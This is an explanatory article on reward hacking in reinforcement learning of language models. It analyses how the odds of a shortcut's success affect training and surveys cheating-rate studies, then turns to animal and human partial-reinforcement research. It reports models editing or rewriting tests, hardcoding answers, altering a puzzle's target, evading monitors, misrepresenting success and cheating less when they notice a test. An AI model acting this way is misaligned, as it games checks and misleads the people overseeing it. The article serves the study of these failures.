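# Randomizing Whether Rule-Bending Shortcuts Succeed Across Reinforcement Learning Environments

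## What does it mean to randomize whether a shortcut succeeds?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it attempt a task, scoring the result and adjusting the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after a model has learned to predict text. They rely on it most for work with a checkable result, such as mathematics and programming. If a model finds an action that scores well but breaks the rules of the task, training strengthens that action just as it would strengthen honest work. Randomizing whether such shortcuts succeed means arranging the training tasks so that breaking the rules sometimes earns a high score, sometimes earns nothing and sometimes loses points.

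### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Training takes place in environments, each of which consists of a task, the tools the model may use and a program that scores the result. The first environments were mathematics and coding problems. Epoch AI, a research group that interviewed people in the field, found that office work, such as filing reports or manipulating spreadsheets, is now growing quickly. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. In a coding environment, a rollout might take dozens of steps as the model opens files, writes code, runs it, reads the error message, tries again and finally submits. The scoring program, often called a verifier or grader, then returns a number, commonly 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

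That number drives an update to the policy, meaning the model's tendencies to act, seen as probabilities of each action in each situation. A widely known recipe appears in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model attempts the same question several times. Rollout *i* receives a reward *rᵢ*, and the algorithm computes an advantage for it, a measure of how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

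*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts to fix one bug and two of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes the steps in the two passing attempts slightly more probable and the steps in the other six slightly less probable. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

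The update uses only the reward, so it raises the probability of everything the model did in a passing rollout, including steps that contributed nothing and steps that broke the rules.

### A coding task with editable tests

A shortcut is an action that could earn reward by breaking a rule or going against the evident intent of the task, such as editing the tests instead of fixing the code. Reward hacking is earning reward through a shortcut. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) attributes it to the use of proxies, as when developers want working code but score whether the code passes a set of tests, because working code is hard to score. NIST, the US standards agency, holds developers responsible for designing training tasks carefully enough that models do not settle on unintended solutions with a high reward.

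In our running example, a model is told to fix a bug in a program. It can edit the file containing the tests, and it scores 1 if every test passes. The model can fix the bug, or it can rewrite the tests so that they pass whatever the code does. *SimHack* (2026) uses 992 medium and hard programming puzzles in which a model can either solve the puzzle or overwrite the checks that decide its score. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave existing models a similar choice, since they could edit the test files or write code that just returns the answers the tests expect.

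Three quantities describe the choice:

- The honest success rate, *h*, is the chance that an attempt without shortcuts earns full reward.
- The payoff probability, *q*, is the chance that a shortcut, once tried, earns full reward.
- The loss, *L*, is the reward subtracted when a shortcut fails. It is zero if failure costs nothing.

An honest attempt then earns *h* on average, and a shortcut earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*L*. Suppose a hard bug has *h* = 0.3 and a shortcut edit works half the time. With no penalty, the edit earns 0.5 on average, more than honest work. With a penalty of one point, it earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, less than honest work. Setting the two averages equal gives a payoff threshold, above which training favours the shortcut.

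The honest success rate depends on the model as much as on the task, and it usually rises during training. It can also be zero, as in *ImpossibleBench*, a set of ordinary programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions. Code that follows the instructions fails the tests, so a model can pass only by taking a shortcut. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses these problems to measure cheating.

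### The payoff designs

The table sets out what a developer can do with the edited tests.

| Design | *q* | *L* | What happens when the model edits the tests and leaves the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 1 | no effect | The scoring program runs the edited tests and gives 1 |
| Never pays | 0 | 0 | The scoring program restores the original tests and gives 0 |
| Pays at random | between 0 and 1 | 0 | The edit sometimes counts and sometimes does not |
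| Costs reward on failure | below 1 | above 0 | If the edit does not count, the model loses points |

The two extremes are common in research. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), for instance, describes an environment of 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, where a model can score by ending the program before any test runs or by hardcoding the expected answers. For comparison, the researchers train models that do not cheat on a second version without those loopholes. Designs between the extremes are much rarer.

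A trap environment has a visible shortcut that always fails or reduces the reward. Some writers call this a honeypot, though they also use that word for tests of finished models, where the shortcut may well work. Unlike in an environment with no shortcut, the model can try the forbidden action in a trap and find out what happens. If the trap has no penalty and the model both edits the tests and fixes the bug, the restored tests pass, the rollout scores 1, and the update reinforces the useless edit along with the fix. Such a trap therefore discourages the edit only to the extent that the model edits the tests *instead of* fixing the bug.

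A payoff probability of one half can be produced in two ways. The scoring program might flip a coin in each rollout. Eight attempts at the same bug, all with edited tests, would then produce about four passes and four fails. Since every rollout contains the same edit, the updates that make editing more likely and those that make it less likely cancel on average. Alternatively, the developer might fix the outcome for each environment, so that editing the tests always succeeds on half of the bugs and never on the rest. If all eight attempts at a bug then edit the tests, they get the same score and the group has no effect on the policy, so the model learns about editing only from groups in which some attempts edit and others do not.

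*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) summarizes research showing that random and systematic scoring mistakes affect training differently. In a simple mathematical model, training with a verifier that makes random mistakes still produces the right behaviour as long as the verifier passes correct work more often than wrong work. Systematic mistakes, where the verifier wrongly passes the same kind of answer each time, can stall training or make it collapse, and a fixed loophole is a mistake of this kind.

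It also matters whether the model can know in advance if a shortcut will succeed. A cue is any feature of an environment that helps predict this. It may be explicit, like a note that the scoring program will restore the tests, or accidental, as when a developer writes all the traps from one template. The small-scale experiments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) use six toy environments in which a feature of the prompt determines whether the hack can succeed, so a model could in principle learn to cheat only on prompts where the hack can work.

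If the developer randomizes whether a shortcut succeeds in each rollout, with the same odds in every environment, the model cannot predict the outcome. If the developer instead randomly fixes the outcome for each environment, it is unpredictable only until the model finds a pattern. Even if the developer removes every other visible difference between environments, the bug itself identifies the environment, so a model that sees the same few hundred problems repeatedly could memorize where the shortcut succeeds.

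### Why anyone would randomize

Developers try to close loopholes, but recent audits show that many remain. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five collections of command-line work. The models succeeded on 409 (22%). On Terminal Bench 2.0, a standard test of such work, they succeeded on 47 of 89.

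The same researchers then automated the repair. They moved the scoring into a separate space that the model could not touch, and had one model search for exploits while another patched them. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, the share of attempts in which Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. When the attacking model could read the scoring program, the share fell only from 99.3% to 63.1%.

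The loopholes an audit finds also depend on the model searching for them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and counted a task as hackable if its tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct one. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable, compared with 57.8% for the stronger Sonnet 5.5. A developer who audits a suite with a current model may therefore miss loopholes that a later model will find during training.

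Real training data also includes wrong work that was accepted. Rajan checked 873 recorded attempts from the data used to train an open coding agent. The dataset's makers had kept all of them because the patches passed their tests, but an AI reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. One patch made an exception for the exact position in a nested data structure that the test checked. Another checked for the random numbers used in the test and returned answers from a table.

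So in a typical training suite, a given shortcut already works in some places and fails in others, in proportions that nobody chose. The audit figures count the tasks on which a model trying to cheat found at least one way to succeed. They don't estimate *q*, which concerns the particular shortcuts that a model tries in training and could be a good deal higher or lower than 22%.

Adding failures on purpose might offset the loopholes that remain. Suppose a suite has 1,000 environments. In 100 of them, unknown to the developers, the model can edit the tests and be rewarded for it. In the other 900, it can't reach the test file. Every edit the model makes succeeds, so *q* = 1. If the developers find and close half of the loopholes, the model has fewer occasions to cheat, but *q* is still 1 on those that are left. If they instead add 300 traps in which the edit is possible but fails, *q* drops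 to 100 in 400, or 0.25. If a successful edit earns one point and a failed edit loses one, the average edit now earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. Developers don't have to plant working shortcuts for this, except in an experiment, because the remaining loopholes already provide the successes.

That calculation makes the strong assumption that the model tries the edit equally often in every environment. If the model can tell the traps from the loopholes, it faces *q* = 0 in the traps and *q* = 1 in the loopholes, so the average of 0.25 doesn't match its chance of success in any environment. Even without a cue to tell them apart, the model may still learn to try the edit. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that reinforcement learning can teach models to try solutions that are unlikely to work if they have no better alternative. On a bug the model cannot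 fix, an edit that is rewarded one time in four and carries no penalty when it fails is still the model's best option.

Developers could instead have a monitor, a program or model that reads rollouts and flags suspected cheating, and subtract reward for each flag. If the monitor misses some cheats, the payoff from cheating is still uncertain, and *q* depends on how often it misses. The model can also change those odds. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports experiments in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, learned during training to evade the monitors.

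### How often leading models cheat in late 2026

The best current comparison of models comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark gives 20 models ordinary agent tasks and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

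The full range is wider than that. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. The four models with downloadable weights cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The scenarios cover only 11 environments with five repeats each, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar rates means little, but the gap between 1% and 60% is real.

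Other tests give much higher figures for good models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the Claude models on a set of honeypots and found average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5. When peralice added a line to the prompt in one environment saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that at least one leading model scores low partly because it can notice tests.

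The wording of the task also matters. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on leading models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate do so. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks in the summer. The problem looks milder in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, but this category is narrower than reward hacking and excludes cheating that the agent admitted.

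### Persistence, recognition and calculation

Mixing shortcuts that succeed with shortcuts that fail could make cheating more persistent. Animals rewarded for a behaviour only some of the time, which is called partial reinforcement, often keep doing it longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. If language models are similar, training on a suite where most shortcuts fail but some still succeed would make cheating rarer but harder to remove with later training.

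If cheating falls instead, the model may have become less inclined to break rules anywhere, or it may have learned the cues that mark the traps, where breaking rules fails. It would behave the same way in the traps in either case, so only an environment unlike any of them could reveal the difference. How can training produce a general reluctance to break rules, and how could anyone tell that from an ability to recognize traps?

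When the reward for a shortcut is uncertain, training also favours a model that is good at estimating it. In the running example, such a model would edit the tests when the bug looks hard, the scoring looks careless and the penalty looks small, and would otherwise do honest work. It would be using expected value to decide whether to follow a rule, comparing the gain from breaking it, multiplied by the chance of success, with the penalty for failure, multiplied by the chance of failure. Does training with uncertain shortcuts teach a model to make that calculation, and does the model keep making it after training, when the odds of getting caught are different?

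## How often must a shortcut pay before training reinforces it?

Training reinforces a shortcut when it earns more on average than the honest attempts it replaces, which can happen even if the shortcut usually fails. With honest success rate *h*, payoff probability *q* and loss *L*, the shortcut is ahead when

*q* − (1 − *q*)*L* > *h*

Collecting the terms with *q* gives *q*(1 + *L*) > *h* + *L*, and therefore

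*q* > (*h* + *L*) / (1 + *L*)

The right-hand side is the payoff threshold. It rises with the honest success rate and with the penalty:

| Honest success rate (*h*) | No penalty (*L* = 0) | One point (*L* = 1) | Three points (*L* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.76 |
| 0 | any payoff at all | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Suppose the model can earn a point by either fixing a bug or editing the tests. If it fixes 40% of bugs when it tries, editing the tests has to succeed more than 40% of the time to earn more on average, or more than 70% of the time if a failed edit loses a point. If the bugs are harder and it fixes only 5%, an unpenalized edit that succeeds 10% of the time earns twice as much as trying to fix the bug. With a one-point penalty, the edit would have to succeed slightly more than half the time. Making shortcuts fail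 more often therefore discourages them strongly on easy tasks but very little on hard ones, unless failed shortcuts are also penalized.

The threshold changes during training because *h* changes. Suppose edits count a quarter of the time and carry no penalty. Editing is the better choice while the model fixes 5% of the bugs, but the worse one if it reaches 30%. The model gets better at fixing bugs only through rollouts in which it tries to, and training makes those rarer as long as editing is the better choice. Whether the model's fix rate passes 25% before those rollouts become too rare depends on how fast the policy changes.

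### How fast the policy moves

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyses the simplest case, in which a program repeatedly chooses among a few fixed actions. The program keeps a score for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Each update changes an action's score by the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward under the current probabilities.

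With only two actions, let *p* be the current probability of the shortcut and let Δ = *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *h* be its lead over honest work. The policy earns *h* + *p*Δ on average. The shortcut beats that by (1 − *p*)Δ and honest work falls short of it by *p*Δ. One update therefore raises the shortcut's score by *ηp*(1 − *p*)Δ, where *η* is the step size, and lowers the honest score by the same amount. The difference between the two scores is the log-odds of the shortcut, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the log-odds change by

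2*η* · *p*(1 − *p*) · Δ

The sign of Δ determines whether the shortcut becomes more or less common, and the factor *p*(1 − *p*) affects only how fast this happens. That factor is largest when the model takes the shortcut in half of rollouts, and about 25 times smaller when it takes the shortcut in 1% of them. If the model never takes the shortcut, *p* stays at 0, however much reward the shortcut would have earned.

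The factor is just as small when the model almost always takes the shortcut. If a model edits the tests in 99% of rollouts and the edits then stop earning reward, it rarely makes the honest attempts that would earn more. Recovery can be even slower with more than two actions. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes how a policy that has settled on an inferior action can take exponentially long to leave it, because the failures of still worse actions push probability back towards the settled one.

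A language model is much more complicated than this. It has no separate score for "edit the tests", and because it uses the same weights for every task, rewarding a test edit on one bug can make test edits more likely on others.

### Why a coin flip changes little

In the two-action update, the change to the policy is proportional to the reward, so the average update depends on the average reward. An edit that earns one point 30% of the time has the same average effect on the policy as an edit that always earns 0.3. Randomizing success does add noise. With *q* = 0.5 and *L* = 1, each edit earns either +1 or −1, although the true average is zero. The standard error of the average reward is 0.1 after 100 edits and 0.01 after 10,000. Luck matters mainly at the start, when edits are rare, because a few penalized failures in a row can make them even rarer before the model has had many chances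 to succeed.

The nearest thing to a direct test of *q* concerns wrong answers instead of broken rules. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and corrupted the verdicts at random. A correct program passed with one probability and a wrong program with another. Here the wrong program takes the place of the shortcut, its chance of passing is *q*, a correct program's chance of passing takes the place of *h*, and there is no penalty. The threshold formula then predicts that accuracy rises as long as correct programs pass more often than wrong ones. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a held-out set of problems. After 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs, the results were:

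| Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The model still improved when wrong programs passed 70% of the time, because correct ones always passed. It lost nearly all of its ability when wrong programs passed 60% of the time and correct ones passed only 50% of the time. These results strongly support the threshold, though only the last row is beyond it. Rad and colleagues also note that their software gave zero reward to answers that ran too long, which may have made the collapse worse. The experiment also started from a model that was already wrong on most attempts, whereas a shortcut usually starts out rare.

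### What comparing attempts within a group changes

Correct programs have the same 30-point lead in the third and fourth rows of that table, but the model learned more in the third. This is probably because Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards when it computes advantages. At the model's starting accuracy, that standard deviation is about 0.19 in the third row and 0.44 in the fourth, so the same lead initially produces updates more than twice as large in the third.

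Comparing attempts within a group causes a more serious problem for traps, because a failed edit becomes less likely only if another attempt at the same bug scores higher. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a hard bug, four by editing the tests and four honestly. If all eight score zero, the model learns nothing and remains just as likely to edit the tests. At least one of the four honest attempts succeeds 87% of the time when *h* = 0.4, but only 19% of the time when *h* = 0.05. A trap without a penalty therefore discourages editing least on the hardest bugs, where even a rare success elsewhere is enough to reinforce the edit.

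A one-point penalty restores the training signal unless all eight attempts are failed edits. In the mixed group, the four failed edits score −1 and the honest failures score 0, which gives advantages of −1 and +1 respectively.

Changing the algorithm does not easily avoid this. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reviews several variants of GRPO that compute the advantage differently and notes that each still yields zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. One method, DAPO, discards such groups and replaces them with groups from other tasks until the batch is full. On a suite of hard bugs, the replacements would include groups in which the only attempt that scored was an edit that happened to count.

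GRPO also amplifies that kind of lucky success. If one attempt in eight scores 1 and the rest score 0, the successful one gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) identifies this disproportionate weight on a single rollout as a problem in its own right. The direction of the update still depends on the average, so without a penalty the shortcut gains only if *q* is greater than *h*. Almost any *q* meets that condition when *h* is close to zero.

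When failed shortcuts are penalized, dividing by the standard deviation can make the threshold formula wrong. Suppose one rollout edits the tests and the other seven make honest attempts that all score 0. The edit's advantage is +2.65 if it succeeds and −2.65 if it fails, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. Editing therefore becomes more common if it succeeds more than half the time, for a penalty of any size. The formula would instead give a threshold of 0.09 for a penalty of 0.1 and 0.91 for a penalty of 10. The size of the penalty does matter when a group contains both successful and failed edits, or when the developer uses a variant such as Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division.

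### How a rare shortcut spreads

Most experiments on the emergence of cheating use a shortcut that always works and carries no penalty, so *q* is close to 1 and the formula predicts that training will favor cheating on any task the model cannot reliably solve. These experiments can still test how the update depends on its other factor, which is how often the model already tries the shortcut.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) isolates the effect of a shortcut's starting frequency, and shows that rarer shortcuts took longer to spread but still did. The company trained a very small model, Llama 3.2-1B, to write a story about an ancient forest, and added a hidden reward whenever a chosen word appeared. The word "midnight" appeared in 1.56% of the untrained model's stories and took 18 training steps to reach half of them. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took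 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was in 47.7% of stories when training ended at step 100. In related runs, the variation in hidden reward between attempts peaked within two steps of takeoff. At that point the share of responses containing the word, *p*, was between roughly a third and just over half, which is close to where *p*(1 − *p*) is largest.

Mentioning Tuesday breaks no rule and doesn't replace honest work, but in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) the model has to choose between solving a puzzle and cheating. It must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returns one file with its solution and another with the test. The scoring program runs the returned files, so the model can rewrite the test so that everything passes, or change the puzzle. One trained model, asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, replaced the target with 175, a number it could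 reach. The researchers checked each answer against the original puzzle but kept that result out of the reward.

The researchers trained eight models directly with GRPO, using eight rollouts per puzzle, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 worked solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2% that passed by cheating. In two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheating peaked at 80% to 90% of rollouts during reinforcement learning. When the cheating examples were removed before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate stayed near zero and the model eventually solved about 78% of the puzzles. In a comparison of fine-tuning sets with 2,000 examples each, a larger share of cheating examples made cheating start sooner.

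The update predicts this for a shortcut that starts near *p* = 0 and is then raised slightly. It doesn't explain why Llama 3.1-8B, given the same examples, still hardly ever cheated.

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models trained on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own vulnerable scoring program and a hint in the problem text. Unless the prompt told them to look for exploits, the models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all. In one run, measured cheating grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and some of that growth came from honest but faulty programs that passed weak tests.

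Lack of ability was probably not the obstacle. When EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the exploits if told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen used less than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models do not readily carry a tendency to cheat from one problem to another. The variety of exploits may also have contributed, because if each of the 26 must be discovered separately, each starts with a much smaller *p*. In *SimHack*, whose main set of puzzles shares a single loophole, small Qwen 3 models learned to cheat fairly easily.

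A follow-up, EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, suggests how such rare behaviour begins. The group fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits, without reinforcement learning, and measured how often the model cheated at successive checkpoints. At the first, it cheated about 0.03% of the time. Most of the early successful exploits came with no reasoning about cheating. At one early checkpoint, 35 of 56 contained none of the words the group searched for, such as "exploit" or "bypass". Later, when cheating was common, only about one in six lacked them. If reinforcement learning works similarly, the first shortcuts it rewards may be accidents.

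### What happens when honest work stalls

According to the formula, training can reinforce a shortcut that rarely succeeds if honest attempts also rarely succeed. In *Countdown-Code*, the two models that learned to cheat without prior examples started around the time their true performance stopped improving. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, the two that learned to cheat after fine-tuning, true performance fell as cheating took over. The plateau is better evidence for the formula, because true performance would fall anyway once cheating had displaced honest attempts.

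Other experiments vary the difficulty deliberately. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, every unmonitored run ended in cheating when the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, compared with 60% of runs when it could solve 49%. Prime Intellect kept the writing task and the hidden word ("silver") the same but changed how it scored the visible part. When a response had to meet all the stated constraints, the visible score stayed near zero, and half the responses contained the hidden word by step 38. When the score was the average over seven constraints, so that the model could improve gradually, it took 77 steps for half the responses to contain the word.

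Prime Intellect also found that the hidden word spread fairly quickly, in 47 to 51 steps, when the task was so easy that the model had a perfect visible score from the start. This result probably does not carry over to editing tests, because a model that already fixes every bug gains nothing by editing them, whereas the hidden word added reward on top of a finished task.

Finished models show the same relationship with difficulty. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding puzzle at five levels of difficulty, and most of the models cheated more as the games got harder. This fits the formula, but we don't know how the models were trained, so the formula may not explain the result.

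Khalifa and colleagues studied the threshold by lowering the reward for a successful cheat. They detected every cheat by checking whether the model had tampered with the files, and subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward. Cheating fell below 20% of rollouts in each case, with larger penalties working better, and honest performance kept improving. With the smallest penalty, a successful cheat still earned 0.75, only slightly less than the 0.78 that the honestly trained version of the same model eventually earned.

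### Predicting when cheating takes over

Starting frequency and difficulty both matter, but neither is enough to predict how a training run will go. *SimHack* reports 325 runs of two small Qwen 3 models and defines the onset of cheating as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheat. Some models that cheated more before training took longer to reach onset. The same starting model also reached it at very different times depending on the learning rate, the order of the puzzles and the number of rollouts per puzzle.

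The researchers built a simulator that resembles the two-action update but tracks, for each puzzle, the probabilities of a correct solution, a cheat and anything else. At each step it draws simulated rollouts, scores them relative to their group as GRPO does, and adjusts the log-odds. It also estimates how much a rewarded cheat on one puzzle raises the chance of cheating on every other puzzle. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the researchers used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups. The typical error was 11.3%. Predicting from five real runs of each set-up gave an error of 23.5%, because repeated runs differ so much by chance.

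Using more rollouts per puzzle could cause training to start reinforcing a shortcut earlier. If a model cheats in 0.5% of rollouts, a group of 16 rollouts has an 8% chance of containing at least one cheat, and a group of 64 has a 27% chance. If a developer uses larger groups to help a model find rare correct solutions, the model will also find rare shortcuts sooner.

Putting the easiest puzzles first, a common practice, also made cheating take over earlier than many other orders did. Only the order changed, not the total difficulty, so this does not contradict the finding that easier problems reduce cheating. *SimHack* suggests that this order concentrates the hard puzzles at the end, where there are few correct solutions to compete with a cheat. The researchers used the simulator to choose four better orders and then tested them in real training. With the same puzzles and reward, the onset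 of cheating came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders.

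## Do animals and people persist longer in behaviour that was rewarded only sometimes?

In most experiments they do, although a simple strengthening rule predicts the opposite. Suppose each reward moves the strength of a habit a tenth of the way towards 1, and each failure moves it a tenth of the way towards 0. A habit that is rewarded every time settles at 1, and one that is rewarded half the time hovers around 0.5. If the rewards then stop, and the animal gives up once the strength drops below 0.1, it gives up after 22 failures if the habit was always rewarded, but after only about 16 if it was rewarded half the time.

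Once rewards stop, animals and people tend to give up a behaviour sooner if it was rewarded every time than if it was rewarded only sometimes. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect and have argued about its cause since 1939. Their theories concern living creatures, so whether the effect also occurs in trained models is a separate question.

### Experiments with people

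The psychologist Lloyd Humphreys published the founding experiments on this question in 1939. In one, people saw a light followed by a puff of air to the eye, and learned to blink at the light. After the puffs stopped, people who had received them on a random half of the trials kept blinking for longer than those who had received them on every trial.

Humphreys also measured expectations directly, in an experiment that Gore (1966) recounts in *The Effect of Contingency on Expectation of Reward in Selective Learning*. Each time a light came on at the left, 78 people recorded whether they expected a second light to follow at the right. In one series, it followed on all of the first 24 trials and on none of the next 12. People came to predict the second light 98% of the time, and after it stopped appearing, this figure took three trials to fall to 10%. In another series, the second light followed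 only half the time during training, and the fall to 10% took nine trials.

Everyone did the reliable series first, so by the second series they already knew the light could stop for good. That should have helped them notice sooner, which makes the result more impressive. Another psychologist, Detambel, had a better objection, that "no" became the right answer once the light stopped, so people were learning a new successful response as well as losing an old one. Detambel had people choose between two keys, neither of which produced the light after training. Their choices drifted towards chance, and did so only somewhat faster if the light had been reliable.

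Lewis and Duncan studied gambling in the 1950s. Gore describes a study in which people put a metal disk into a modified slot machine and pulled a lever. The machine paid out on either 100% or 25% of eight plays, then stopped paying. Players could quit at any time, and those paid on 25% of plays persisted longer. Other people only watched the experimenter play or heard the game described, and the payout rate affected them only if they also received rewards.

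Lewis and Duncan also asked people to rate their chance of winning from 1 to 6 in a game that paid on 0%, 11%, 33%, 67% or 100% of nine trials, depending on the group. Ratings rose highest in the group that always won, and fell fastest there when the winning stopped. Gore found the same pattern when people had to discover which of eight responses paid.

A 1950 review by Jenkins and Stanley covered 17 studies, 11 with animals and six with people. *Resistance to extinction and rate of lever-pulling in human subjects* (Van Fleet, 1963) reports that all 17 found greater persistence after partial reward. Van Fleet then ran two experiments in which pulling two levers in the right order earned people chips between 25% and 100% of the time. People kept pulling longer when the right order had earned chips less often.

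However, rarer reward does not always produce more persistence. In an eyelid experiment that Van Fleet describes, people who received the puff of air on 50% or 75% of trials persisted longer than those who received it on 25% or 100%. Grant and Schipper, who ran the experiment, suggested that rarer reward has two opposing effects. It makes the end of reward harder to notice, which increases persistence, but it also leaves people with a weaker habit to begin with, and with no habit at all if the reward never comes.

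Persistence after partial reinforcement is a popular explanation for why gamblers keep playing through long losing runs. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* cites research in which frequent gamblers took longer than recreational ones to stop responding after rewards ended, but the same research described the evidence on partial reinforcement in gambling as sparse.

### Thousands of unrewarded pecks

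The psychologist B. F. Skinner began studying partial reward by accident. One Saturday afternoon around 1930, he was running out of homemade food pellets, so he began rewarding a rat's lever presses only once a minute, and the rat kept pressing. In *Schedules of Reinforcement*, Ferster and Skinner (1957) published more than 70,000 hours of recordings, mostly of pigeons, covering about a quarter of a billion responses.

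Many of these schedules depend on time. On a one-minute schedule, the first peck after a minute has passed earns food, and earlier pecks earn nothing. In *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, Skinner (1950) compared what pigeons did when food stopped after different schedules of this kind. One bird had received food at regular one-minute intervals, and it stopped pecking in just under two hours. In another case, where the intervals were irregular, averaged one minute and never exceeded about two, pecking lasted eight hours. Skinner then used irregular intervals that averaged five minutes and sometimes exceeded 21. After food stopped, a pigeon with enough practice on this schedule made more than 6,000 pecks with little change in speed.

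These records come from single birds with different amounts of training, so they are better evidence of how extreme persistence can become than of what causes it. Skinner's own explanation was novelty. In a classroom demonstration, nine pigeons learned to peck a yellow triangle. Their pecking dropped sharply when a red triangle replaced it, and they pecked rapidly again when the yellow one came back, although no peck had earned food since the switch to red. Skinner argued that extinction after constant reward resembles the switch to red, because the bird has never before pecked without soon eating. For a bird that has often gone 20 minutes without food, the first 20 minutes of extinction are not new.

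### Rival explanations

Mowrer and Jones had similarly proposed in 1945 that animals persist because partial reward makes extinction hard to tell apart from training, an idea now known as discrimination theory. The theory predicts that making the two phases more alike will prolong the behaviour. A simulation in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* gives it some support. The simulated learner used the time since its last reward to judge which phase it was in, and it persisted longer after partial reward.

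Abram Amsel attributed persistence to frustration. An animal that expects food and finds none becomes frustrated, and if it keeps going and is then rewarded, frustration becomes a signal to continue. Skinner had noticed a similar reaction in pigeons, which cooed, flapped their wings and moved rapidly around the cage when food stopped, but reacted less after repeated extinctions. Amsel's theory predicts that failures build persistence only after the animal has come to expect a reward, because earlier failures are not frustrating.

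E. J. Capaldi attributed this persistence to memory. An animal on a partial schedule often acts while it remembers a recent failure, and is sometimes rewarded. It therefore learns to act when it remembers failing, as it will during extinction, when rewards stop. On this account, the order of outcomes matters. A rat that receives five rewards followed by five failures has never succeeded after a failure, so it should give up sooner than a rat whose failures and rewards alternate. A rat that has succeeded after three failures in a row should outlast one that has never had more than one failure between rewards.

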